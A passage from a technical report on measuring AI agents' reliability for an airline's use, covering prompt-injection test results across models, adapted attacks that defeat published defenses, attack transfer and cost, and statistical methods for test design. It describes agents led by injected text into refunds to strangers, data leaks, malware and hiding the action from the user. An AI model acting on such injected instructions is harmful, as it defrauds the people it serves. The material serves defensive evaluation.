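Measured curves usually rise more slowly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, reported one of the earliest in January 2025. CAISI's *Technical Blog* describes running five attacks 25 times each on an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Later figures come from the security firm Gray Swan and from two Anthropic system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5 appears in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reports the February 2026 figures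 for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparison based on 1,130 attacks.

| Agent's model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
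| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The curves flatten because some tasks are vulnerable and others aren't. If task i has its own chance a_i, the measured curve is the average of 1 − (1 − a_i)^k over the tasks. That average can never be higher than the curve calculated from the average a, and it falls further below as the tasks differ more. Two invented agents with the same success rate on a single attempt illustrate this:

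| Attempts | Every task vulnerable at 2% | One task in ten vulnerable at 20%, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 9% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |

The second agent is safer only against an attacker who can't choose which task to attack. An attacker who knows which tasks are vulnerable succeeds against it within ten attempts 89% of the time.

Anthropic's results for Opus 5 operating a screen are an extreme real case of vulnerability concentrated in one scenario. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.54%. If attempts had succeeded independently at that rate in every scenario, about nine scenarios would have had at least one success. All 15 successes were in the same scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%. An airline that saw only the overall rate would conclude that its agent was slightly vulnerable everywhere,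 when it should be finding out what was different about that scenario.

Testers should publish the share of attempts that succeeded, the share of scenarios with at least one success, and the number of attempts per scenario. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 equals 11 of 14, which probably means that all 200 attempts failed in each of the other three scenarios.

Attackers who learn from their failures push the curve the other way, because their later attempts are more likely to succeed than their earlier ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. For several models, the line got steeper between 4,000 and 9,000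 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing something that had worked.

Detection limits the number of attempts. If the airline notices each failed attempt with probability d and then shuts the attacker out, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

a / (a + d(1 − a))

With *a* = 2%, this is 67% if the airline notices one failed attack in a hundred and 17% if it notices one in ten. Improving detection may be easier than lowering *a*. The formula does not hold if the attacker can return under a new name or practice elsewhere, for instance by buying access to the same model and testing attacks in private.

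### What the attacker knows

CAISI's evaluation also measured how much more often an attack succeeds when it is designed for its target. The strongest attack already included in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model using some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. It also worked in the Slack, travel and banking environments, so attackers may not need to know much about the system.

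*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) repeated this comparison for 12 published defenses, some against prompt injection and some against users trying to get forbidden content from a model. Most of the papers introducing these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers adapted attacks to each defense using automated search, training by trial and error, and human attackers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. The attack success rate against two defenses that emphasize the user's own instructions rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to above 95% with adapted ones. Against a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%.

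Knowing how the defense works helped attackers, but less than might be expected. Automated search succeeded against one defense 76% of the time with no information about it and 95% of the time with full knowledge. In AgentDojo, correct information about the user and the model raised the attack success rate only from 45.8% to 47.7%, whereas a wrong guess about either roughly halved it.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the cost of the attacks, but an airline has to consider it, because someone who wants a $400 refund won't rent a cluster of processors to get it. But the researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 participants, with only limited information, broke every defense they attacked. On a selected set of cases, the participants together succeeded on all of them, while the automated search succeeded on 69%. Attacks can also spread, so someone can use one without having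 paid to develop it.

Dziemian and colleagues tested how well attacks carry over between models by running 2,679 successful attacks from their contest against every model. The attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A list of attacks collected from weak models will therefore make a strong model look invulnerable. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also highlights this asymmetry.

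Attack lists also go out of date. Anthropic stopped reporting one public benchmark in 2026 because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The replacement, the set of 1,130 attacks, is newer but also fixed. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score isn't comparable, because participants had developed some of the attacks against that model.

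### Where the attack enters

An agent can meet an attack in a code file, on a web page or in a message, and its resistance can differ greatly between them. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 gives separate results for three types of agent. The figures below are for models with extended reasoning and without additional safeguards. They show the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios broken:

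| Model | Coding agent, 200 attempts per scenario | Agent operating a screen, 200 attempts | Browser agent, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |

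Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had similar results in coding, but in the browser, attacks succeeded eight times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 5. Figures can't be compared across columns, because the attacks and the number of attempts differ. The coding figures may also make the newest models look safer than they are, because Anthropic's contractor tuned the coding attacker on earlier models.

Reasoning settings also affect how often attacks succeed, and the direction of the effect can differ by task type. With extended reasoning switched off, the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 rose from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding but fell from 31.5% to 17.8% in the browser.

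Across the 13 models in the contest, attacks succeeded most often against agents that call tools (4.82% of attempts), followed by agents that operate a screen (3.13%) and coding agents (2.51%). Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception, since attacks on it succeeded more often when it operated a screen (16.2%) than when it called tools (8.9%). The airline needs separate cells for attachments, web pages and messages from partner companies if its agent reads all three.

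Results from different developers often can't be compared. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, according to VentureBeat. That corresponds to an attack success rate of 3.7%, the same as Anthropic's browser figure for Opus 5. But OpenAI's number comes from known attacks on one type of system, while Anthropic's comes from professional attackers who had ten attempts at each of 129 environments.

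### What the attack achieves

The 57% average in CAISI's test covers five attacks with very different consequences, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to running a malicious program on the user's computer. The attack that ran the malicious program often succeeded, and it could have let an attacker do much else. Attempts to steal and delete the user's largest files succeeded less often, but CAISI points out that harm this serious matters even at a low rate. The airline needs separate rates for changed seats, refunds paid to strangers and leaked passenger lists.

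A test's definition of success can also leave out some of the harm. In the contest, most attacks counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack success rate was 8.5% by that definition, but it carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. Hidden attacks are worse because nobody knows to reverse the action. But an airline whose agent pays a stranger has still lost the money if the agent mentions the payment, so the airline should report both rates.

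### Whether attacks belong in the average

To include attacks in the overall success rate, the airline would need q, the share of requests that carry one. The overall rate would then be

R = (1 − q) r₀ + q r₁

where r₀ is success without attack and r₁ is success under attack. For the third agent in the invented example, with q at one in 1,000, R is 91.996% instead of 92%. The attacks disappear in the rounding, even though the refunds they steal may be the airline's most expensive failures.

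It is still worth estimating how often attacks succeed. An airline already budgets for card fraud from records of past losses. Some injections resemble this fraud because attackers plant them on public pages and wait for any agent to read them. A frequency estimate also lets the airline compare agents and decide what a safeguard is worth. If the airline allowed only agents that nobody can break, it would have none to use, since the contest's participants broke all 13 models. The airline does not hold its staff to that standard either, although swindlers sometimes deceive them.

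But q depends on the agent's weaknesses. An attack is worth trying if a × G > c, where a is the success rate, G is what a success brings the attacker and c is the cost of an attempt. At a success rate of 3%, an attempt is worth $12 to the attacker for a $400 refund and $1.20 for a $40 refund. If an attempt costs $5 in time and trouble, the airline would see attacks on large refunds and almost none on small ones. If someone then published an attack that works every time, attempts at $40 refunds would become worthwhile too, and last year's q could not be used to predict next month's.

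Successful attacks also come in clusters, because the same text can work on every copy of an agent at once, whereas a swindler has to deceive the airline's employees one at a time. In the contest, a single template with minor changes worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Losses may therefore be small in most months and very large in one.

The alternative is a worst-case limit, which assumes that the attack works. If the agent can pay up to $400 per request, and staff would notice a wave of false refunds after 50 payments, the airline could lose $20,000. The airline then decides whether it can bear that loss, without using an attack success rate. The weakness of this approach is that it doesn't account for how well a model resists attacks. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 would have the same limit, even though attacks succeeded far less often against one of them.

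The airline should keep adversarial cells out of the average and report them beside it. For small, reversible losses, such as a changed seat, a frequency estimate with a wide range for q is good enough. For payments to strangers and leaked passenger data, the airline should decide by the worst-case limit and can use the attack success rate to help choose between agents that meet it. Dziemian and colleagues' caution about their results supports this division. They say their rates shouldn't be read as measures of security in real use, because the participants spread their effort unevenly and could see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause.

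They describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. This is true of the attackers' knowledge, since they knew more than most real attackers would. But more skilled attackers could exceed the rates, which include every failed attempt by beginners. Each of the four most widely applicable groups of attacks came entirely from a different participant, and an airline facing any of those four people should expect a rate well above the average.

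### When no attack succeeds

None of the attacks on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in any of the 129 environments when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, shows how easily people can mistake such a result for immunity.

If n randomly chosen scenarios produce no successful attack, the share of vulnerable scenarios is below

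1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence, or roughly 3/n. For 129 scenarios, that is 2.3%. The 1,290 attempts would give 0.23%, but repeats can't replace separate scenarios. Even the 2.3% applies only to environments like those in the test and to attackers of the same skill making ten attempts. It says nothing about an eleventh attempt by someone better.

The result also applies only to the whole configuration, which includes one program that inspects what the agent reads and another that blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attackers broke 11 of the 129 environments when the agent ran on Opus 5. Adding them cut the number from 81 to one even for Opus 4.8, so most of the protection comes from the safeguards. An airline that runs Opus 5 in its own harness can't claim zero broken environments unless it has equivalent programs and has tested them.

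Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both programs independently. If each missed 10% of attacks and their misses were unrelated, only 1% would get through. But an attacker can design one text to get past both, and Nasr and colleagues report that their adapted attacks still worked against several safeguards combined.

If no attacks succeed against an agent, that is stronger evidence that its safeguards work when the same attacks succeed against an agent without them. If the attacks fail against both, the tester has learned only that the attacks are weak. The airline should therefore also run the attacks on an agent without safeguards, and check the logs to confirm that the protected agent read them. Anthropic's test meets both conditions, since the attacks worked without the safeguards and the company chose environments in which the agent always sees the attack.

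Nasr and colleagues point out that a test can't prove that a defense is robust, only fail to prove that it is broken. A test in which no attack succeeds is therefore stronger evidence the harder the testers tried. When the airline reports such a result, it should also publish the number of attackers, how much time they had, what they knew and how many attempts they made. It should repeat the test when the model changes. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026. By July, Anthropic's coding attacker was succeeding in 7% to 17% of attempts against the later Opus 4.8. The published figures don't show how much of the change came from a weaker model and how much from a harder test, but in either case an airline would have been wrong to rely on the February result when upgrading.

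## Combining conditions and deciding how many runs to make

Testing every combination of conditions quickly becomes expensive. Suppose an airline sorts its requests into six types and chooses four loads, three levels of clarity and three adversarial settings (no attack, a known attack, and an attack adapted to its agent). That makes 6 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 216 cells. With 20 tasks per cell and five runs of each task, the profile takes 21,600 runs. At an assumed $0.50 per run, the airline would pay $10,800 for each version of the agent.

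Staff time may cost more than the runs. The same 20 refund requests can serve every refund cell, so the airline needs only 120 basic requests. But each request needs three versions with different levels of clarity, and someone has to check all 360.

If the agent never reads outside material for two of the six request types, the two kinds of attack don't apply to those types. The airline can then drop 48 cells, which still leaves 168.

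### Choosing which combinations to test

| Design | Cells | Runs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 13 | 1,300 | Shows no combined effects |
| Pairwise covering design | 24 | 2,400 | Skips most combinations of three conditions |
| Full grid | 216 | 21,600 | Costs the most, and each cell still has only 20 tasks |

To vary one factor at a time, the airline starts from a normal cell, such as clear refund requests with no load and no attack, and changes only one condition in each of the other cells. The 13 cells are the normal one plus five other request types, three other loads, two other levels of clarity and two kinds of attack. This design can't detect combined effects, and it measures the effect of load only on refunds, so the airline has to assume load affects cancellations in the same way.

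In a pairwise covering design, every pair of settings from different factors appears together in at least one cell. Six request types and four loads form 24 pairs, so the design needs at least 24 cells. In this case 24 are enough. Number the request types i from 0 to 5, the loads j from 0 to 3, and the levels of clarity and adversarial settings from 0 to 2. Then, for each pair of i and j, use

clarity = (i + j) mod 3, adversarial setting = (i + 2j) mod 3

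where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3.

These 24 cells contain only 78 of the 234 possible combinations of three settings. The design may therefore miss a failure that occurs only when the passenger is vague, the service is slow and an attachment contains hidden instructions.

Covering designs work well for ordinary software, where a bad pair of settings often causes the same failure every time. An agent, by contrast, may fail on 30% of runs in one cell and 10% in another. A low success rate shows that something in the cell causes failures, but each cell contains six pairs of settings, so the airline needs further tests to find out which pair is responsible.

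A covering design is also a poor way to choose cells that involve attackers, because attackers can look for the combinations that the airline skipped. The airline should directly test any cell that outsiders can reach and in which the agent can pay money.

### When two conditions interact

Two conditions interact if together they change reliability by more or less than their separate effects predict. The prediction depends on how one combines the separate effects. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of requests in normal conditions, 90% under load and 80% when the request is ambiguous:

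| Way to combine the effects | Calculation | Predicted success with both |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract points | 95 − 5 − 15 | 75% |
| Multiply success rates | 95% × (90/95) × (80/95) | 76% |
| Add log-odds | Odds of 9 × 4 / 19 = 1.9 | 65% |
| Multiply failure rates | 5% × 2 × 4 = 40% failures | 60% |

The third row uses the odds of success, which are 19 to 1 in normal conditions, 9 to 1 under load and 4 to 1 with ambiguity. Load divides the odds by 19/9 and ambiguity divides them by 19/4. Adding effects in log-odds is the same as multiplying odds.

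If the agent succeeds on 70% of requests with both conditions, the combination is worse than expected according to the first two rows and better than expected according to the last two. None of these scales is the true one. Subtracting points is natural for counting extra failures, but it can predict a success rate below zero. Log-odds can't, which is one reason statistical models use them. The airline should choose a scale before it sees the results and always report the 70%, which doesn't depend on the scale.

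Reversals are an exception because they are interactions on every scale. In the first example in this report, agent A was better at routine requests and agent B was better at hard ones, and no change of units can put the same agent ahead on both.

Interactions take far more data to estimate than single effects, because the estimate combines four success rates and the error in each one adds to the total. With 100 independent runs in each of the four cells, the estimated interaction has a standard error of 7.1 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about ±14 points. A margin of ±5 points would take about 780 runs per cell. Running the same tasks in all four cells reduces these numbers by an amount that depends on how similar the agent's results on each task are across the cells.

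### Rewording and faults in one experiment

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested rewording, tool faults and repetition together. It defines a reliability surface, R(k, ε, λ), as pass^k averaged over tasks, with rewording at intensity ε and tool faults at intensity λ. At ε = 0.1, the test replaced words with synonyms, changed date formats and reordered the conditions in a request. At ε = 0.2, it also paraphrased requests, added irrelevant information and included corrections partway through. At λ = 0.2, 15–20% of tool calls failed.

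The 20 tasks included five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program checked the final records. Gupta used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both long since replaced by newer models. Each ran in ReAct, a harness that alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and in Reflexion, which adds a step where the agent reflects on its failures.

With three levels of rewording, two levels of faults, two harnesses and two runs per setting, each model made 480 runs. Another 320 runs compared different types of fault, for a total of 1,280. The main results were as follows:

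| Intensity of rewording | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.9% | 95.0% |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| 0.2 | 88.1% | 88.8% |

Gemini's fall from 96.9% to 88.1% is the best-supported result. The figures fit 155 and 141 successes in 160 runs, a drop of 8.8 points with a margin of about ±6 if the runs were independent. They weren't, because each level had 20 tasks with eight runs each. The 14 extra failures could have come from just two tasks, perhaps because the rewording changed what those two requests meant. GPT-4o's similar drop makes it less likely that chance variation between runs explains the result, but GPT-4o attempted the same 20 tasks. The experiment therefore shows that rewording hurt these two models on these tasks, and gives only a rough idea of the effect on other tasks. It provides no evidence that the stronger rewording did more harm than the weaker one.

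The other comparisons are much weaker:

- Gemini's overall score was 0.6 points above GPT-4o's, which is a difference of three successes in 480 runs. Even with independent runs, the margin would be almost ±4 points. Gupta is on firmer ground in recommending Gemini for its cost, which was 82 times lower.
- ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. The gap of 14 points has a margin of about ±17, so it doesn't establish that simpler harnesses cope better with faults.
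- Rate limits appeared to be the most harmful fault, with a success rate of 93.75%, compared with 96.25% for a mixture of faults. In 80 runs each, that is a difference of two runs.

The published surface also can't show whether rewording and faults interact, because its baseline is unsound. It puts the combined result at 84.0% and plots 96.88% as Gemini's result with no rewording and no faults. But only 80 of Gemini's runs had neither, and no whole number of successes out of 80 gives 96.88%. The figure fits 155 successes in all 160 runs without rewording, half of which had faults. Similarly, the paper labels Gemini's overall 91.04% as pass^2, but it equals 437 successes in 480 single runs and can't come from 240 pairs.

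Gupta also summarizes each surface by its volume:

V = ∫∫∫ R(k, ε, λ) dk dε dλ

The volume was 0.900 for ReAct and 0.875 for Reflexion. But a volume is an average over the surface, so it has the same weakness as a single success rate. The range of the integral sets the weights, so a day when a quarter of tool calls fail counts as much as a normal day. The definition also integrates ε and λ from 0 to 1, although the experiment tested values only up to 0.2. The airline could instead use the surface itself, weighted by its own outage records.

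A second benchmark, *ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026), also varies both instruction quality and tool failures. It models each tool's errors with fixed probabilities and supplies workflows calculated to maximize the expected success rate under them. An airline could use such a calculation to separate an agent's own mistakes from failures that would occur even with the best plan.

### What the runs in one cell can show

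Suppose the agent succeeds on 18 of 20 tasks in a cell, with one run of each. The usual formula gives 90% ± 13 points, or 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p̂ is the observed success rate, n is the number of independent runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 18 successes in 20 runs, the Wilson interval is 70% to 97%. An airline that requires a 90% success rate can't tell from this result whether the agent meets that rate. If all 20 runs succeed, the interval is 84% to 100%.

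Showing very high reliability takes many more runs. By the formula used for tests in which no attack succeeds, the airline needs about 300 independent runs without a failure to claim at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence, and about 3,000 to claim at least 99.9%. If one run fails, the airline needs about 470 runs in total to claim at least 99%.

A good agent can easily fail such a test. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. An airline that wants good agents to pass needs a larger test that allows a few failures.

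#### Repeated runs of the same tasks

These calculations assume that every run is independent, which is wrong when the agent runs each task several times. The within-task correlation is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 0 if every task has the same chance of success and 1 if each task always succeeds or always fails. With N runs per task and a correlation of c, the number of independent runs that would give the same information is

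total runs / (1 + (N − 1)c)

For 100 runs on 20 tasks with a correlation of 0.6, the effective sample size is 100 / 3.4, or about 29. The earlier ShellBench figures for GPT-6 Astra imply a correlation of about 0.63, so 0.6 is realistic.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) points out that the correlation depends on both the tasks and the agent, so the airline can't take it from another benchmark. It also depends on which differences are included. After *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) removed the differences in average score between tasks, 39% of the remaining variance lay between groups of repeated runs and 61% within them. The between-group share rose to 46% when the paper counted only runs that made a genuine attempt, but it warns that selecting runs by their outcome can bias the estimate.

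Different tasks can be related too. For the airline, twenty refund requests that all depend on the same fare rule provide an amount of information closer to that of one task than of twenty. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, so the test carried about as much information as 1,000 unrelated questions. On another reading test, the same correction increased the standard error by only 10%.

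The right interval also depends on what the airline wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all similar questions. The interval for all similar questions is wider because the test might have included different ones. The airline needs this wider interval to forecast how the agent will handle next month's passengers, but accuracy on the fixed set is enough to check whether an update broke its existing tests.

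#### Comparing cells

To compare two cells, the airline should run the same tasks in both, as in the load tests. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistics package for AI tests, also recommends such paired comparisons. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so a cell of 20 tasks is only five above the minimum.

Miller gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test can reliably detect. With n tasks, K runs of each in both cells, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it becomes

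δ = 2.8 √((ω² + 2σ²/K) / n)

where ω² is the variance between tasks in the true difference and σ² is the average noise in a single run. Miller's illustrative values are 1/9 and 1/6. With 20 tasks and five runs, the smallest detectable difference is 26 points. These values assume that tasks range evenly from impossible to certain, so the result would be smaller for an agent that nearly always succeeds. Even so, a full grid of 21,600 runs would miss many differences between individual cells that matter to the airline. A 10-point difference would take about 140 tasks per cell.

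A profile also allows many comparisons. If none of the differences is real and the airline makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. If it compares each of the other 215 cells with the normal one, it should expect about 11 false alarms. A threshold of 0.25% for each of the 20 comparisons would bring the overall chance back to about 5%, but the airline would then miss more real differences. If it can run more tests, it is better to retest the suspicious cells on fresh tasks, as with categories found in the data.

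### Borrowing information from similar cells

The airline can use partial pooling, which estimates each cell's success rate partly from that cell's runs and partly from similar cells, relying more on the cell's own runs when there are more of them. Using only a cell's own runs would give very noisy estimates, while assuming that every cell has the same success rate would hide the differences a profile is meant to measure.

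A simple hierarchical logistic model does this with one equation for each cell:

ln(r / (1 − r)) = μ + type + load + clarity + attack + u

Here r is the cell's success rate and μ is the log-odds of success in the normal cell. The next four terms are the effects of the cell's settings, and each effect is the same in every cell with that setting. The last term, u, is the cell's own departure from the sum of those effects. The model assumes that u is normally distributed across cells, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If σ is 0, the conditions don't interact in log-odds. If σ is very large, results from one cell don't help estimate the success rate in another. The program that fits the model estimates σ from all the cells together.

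As a rough guide, the estimate for a cell in log-odds is

w × (the cell's own result) + (1 − w) × (the prediction from its settings)

with w = σ² / (σ² + s²), where s is the standard error of the cell's own result. In the earlier example, the separate effects of load and ambiguity predict a success rate of 65% when both are present. Suppose the agent succeeds on only 40% of the tasks in that cell, with one run of each:

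| Tasks in the cell | Pooled estimate if σ = 0.1 | Pooled estimate if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 52% |
| 200 | 57% | 42% |

Pooling helps if the low result was bad luck. But if load and ambiguity really make the agent fail 60% of the time, the estimate in the top left corner hides the interaction the airline wanted to find. Pooled estimates are usually more accurate on average across all cells, but they can be less accurate for cells that really are unusual.

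Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute developed a set of such models for AI tests, described in *HiBayES*. Their worked examples group results by model, subject and benchmark, and they recommend the method particularly when there are fewer than 20 results per group. The models are Bayesian, so the user has to state in advance which values of σ are plausible. For the spread between subjects, the examples use a distribution with 95% of its weight below 0.2. At a success rate of 80%, a σ of 0.1 means that groups typically differ from their prediction by only 1.6 points.

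That assumption did no harm in the first example. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a far wider gap than the assumption suggests, but the 8,025 answers easily outweighed it. An airline with 20 tasks per cell has too little data for that, so it should allow larger values of σ and check the choice by simulating profiles from the model before adding any data. If nearly all the simulated cells have similar success rates, the assumption is too strict. Luettgau and colleagues also recommend such simulations.

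Their third example shows that the model must also account for repeated runs of the same task. On most GAIA tasks, agents either passed every run or failed every run. A model that treats all the runs in a group as equally likely to succeed can't reproduce this pattern. The researchers therefore gave each task its own success rate, drawn from a distribution shared by all tasks. Without this step, the airline's intervals would be too narrow.

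One of their rules treats two success rates as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This is unsafe for a reliability profile because a cell with very few runs has such a wide interval that almost any other interval fits inside it. The airline could then declare a new condition harmless only because it had run few tests. To show that two cells are equivalent, it should decide what difference it can tolerate, say 3 points, and then check that the whole interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3 points.

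The model can also predict success rates for cells that the airline never tested, such as the 192 that the covering design leaves out. If the settings predict 65% and σ is 0.5, the true rate in an untested cell could easily be anywhere from 42% to 83%, even if the airline knew the effects of the settings exactly. Such a prediction is precise enough for deciding what to test next, but not for letting an agent pay refunds. The airline should also be wary of pooling results from tested cells that involve attackers, because pooling pulls the estimates for the weakest cells toward the average, and attackers look for those cells.

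To guard against these errors, the profile should show each cell's raw result next to its pooled estimate. If the two are far apart, the airline should run more tasks in that cell.

### Where to spend further runs

More runs are worth paying for when they could change a decision. Suppose the airline requires a success rate of 90% and has these invented results, with a different task for each run:

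| Cell | Successes | 95% interval | More runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear refunds | 290 of 300 | 94% to 98% | No, clearly high enough |
| Clear refunds, slow payment service | 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% | Yes |
| Ambiguous refunds, slow payment service | 8 of 20 | 22% to 61% | No, clearly too low |

The third cell has the widest interval, but narrowing it wouldn't change the decision. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian way to report test results, recommends adding runs until every interval reaches a width fixed in advance. Most of the new runs would then go to the third cell, so this rule suits a published table better than an airline's decision. However, its stopping point doesn't depend on whether the agent looks good. If the airline instead checked the second cell after every few runs and stopped as soon as the interval rose above 90%, it would approve too many bad agents. It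 should fix the number of extra runs before it starts, or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

If the aim is to estimate the overall success rate, the best number of runs in a cell is proportional to

w_c √(r_c(1 − r_c))

where w_c is the cell's share of the task mix and r_c is its success rate. Agent A from the opening example succeeds on 95% of routine requests and 50% of hard ones. At the 80/20 mix, 36% of the runs should go to hard requests, although they make up only 20% of the mix. Rare cells where a mistake is very costly get few runs under this formula, so the airline should set a separate minimum for them.

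#### New tasks or more repeats

Within a cell, the airline can add new tasks or run its existing tasks more times. With a within-task correlation of 0.6, going from one run per task to five reduces the variance of the average by 32%, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than 40%. Running five times as many tasks once each takes the same number of runs and reduces the variance by 80%.

New tasks also cost money to write and check. If a new task costs C_t, a run costs C_r and the within-task correlation is c, the most efficient number of runs per task is

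√((C_t / C_r) × (1 − c) / c)

If a task costs $30 in staff time and a run costs $0.50, the formula gives about six runs per task. If the airline can instead take a request and its correct result from the ticket archive for $2, the formula gives one or two. It applies only to the average success rate, not to pass^k.

The balance can differ between cells with the same success rate. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, compares word problems about tables with questions about whether logical arguments are valid. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on each set. Results varied more between questions on the tables, and more between attempts at the same question on the arguments. A tester would therefore gain more from new questions in the first set and from repeats in the second. For agents, *SaaS-Bench* found that scores varied most between runs on complex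 tasks across several applications, and least on simple tasks in one application. It attributes this to complex tasks having more points at which runs can diverge.

A small pilot can show which kind of variation is larger before the airline pays for the main test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies an older method from educational and psychological testing, which separates the variation in scores by source, such as tasks and harnesses, and then calculates how reliable a larger test would be. The paper studies whether a ranking of agents would stay the same with new tasks, harnesses or benchmarks. If the ranking depends on the harness, adding tasks in a single harness won't make it more dependable. A pilot can also save money by showing that fewer runs are enough. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend 36 benchmark runs to detect a 1-point improvement in a typical agent, but the most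 consistent setup they tested would need only eight.

In the first stage, the airline could reasonably use the 24-cell covering design with 20 tasks per cell. Running each task once takes 480 runs. Running each twice takes 960 and also shows how much results vary on the same task. The hierarchical model then gives a rough estimate for all 216 cells. In the second stage, the airline could run 100 fresh tasks in each of six cells whose success rates are close to the required rate or differ sharply from the model's prediction, and 300 more in one cell where it wants to claim 99%. With two runs per task in the first stage and one in the second, the total is 1,860 runs, less than a tenth of the full grid. Most of the 216 cells would still have only a prediction, and the profile should mark them as untested.

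## Setting limits on use and checking that they still hold

An airline with a reliability profile can use it to decide which requests the agent may handle alone. It first has to replace the task mix of its tests with the mix of its live requests, because it designed the tests to get enough runs in every cell. In the formula R = Σ w_c r_c, the weights w_c then become each cell's share of live use. In this invented example, the airline receives 10,000 requests a week:

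| Cell | Share of requests | Success rate | Failures per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine and clear | 70% | 97% | 210 |
| Routine and ambiguous | 15% | 80% | 300 |
| Complex and clear | 12% | 75% | 300 |
| Complex and ambiguous | 3% | 40% | 180 |
| All requests | 100% | 90.1% | 990 |

If s_c is the standard error of the success rate in cell c, the standard error of the average is √(Σ w_c² s_c²). Suppose the airline tested 300, 100, 100 and 50 separate requests in the four cells, once each. The standard error is then 1.1 points, so the true number of failures could be between about 780 and 1,200 a week.

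The calculation also assumes that the four cells cover all live requests. Suppose instead that the tested cells cover only 90% of requests, with an average success rate of 95%. If the agent fails on every request in the untested 10%, its overall success rate is 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. If it succeeds on all of them, the rate is 95.5%.

The gap between these bounds always equals the untested share, so more runs in the tested cells can't narrow it. Assuming that the untested requests also succeed 95% of the time is probably optimistic, since people tend to leave out cases that are hard to write tests for. If the airline has good reason to believe that the agent succeeds on at least half of them, the lower bound rises to 90.5%. The airline could also send the untested 10% to staff, so that the agent no longer handles them.

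### Setting a minimum for each cell

The airline can let the agent act alone, have staff review what it proposes, narrow its permissions, or make it refuse and pass the request to staff. The choice depends on how often the agent fails in the cell and how much harm a failure causes.

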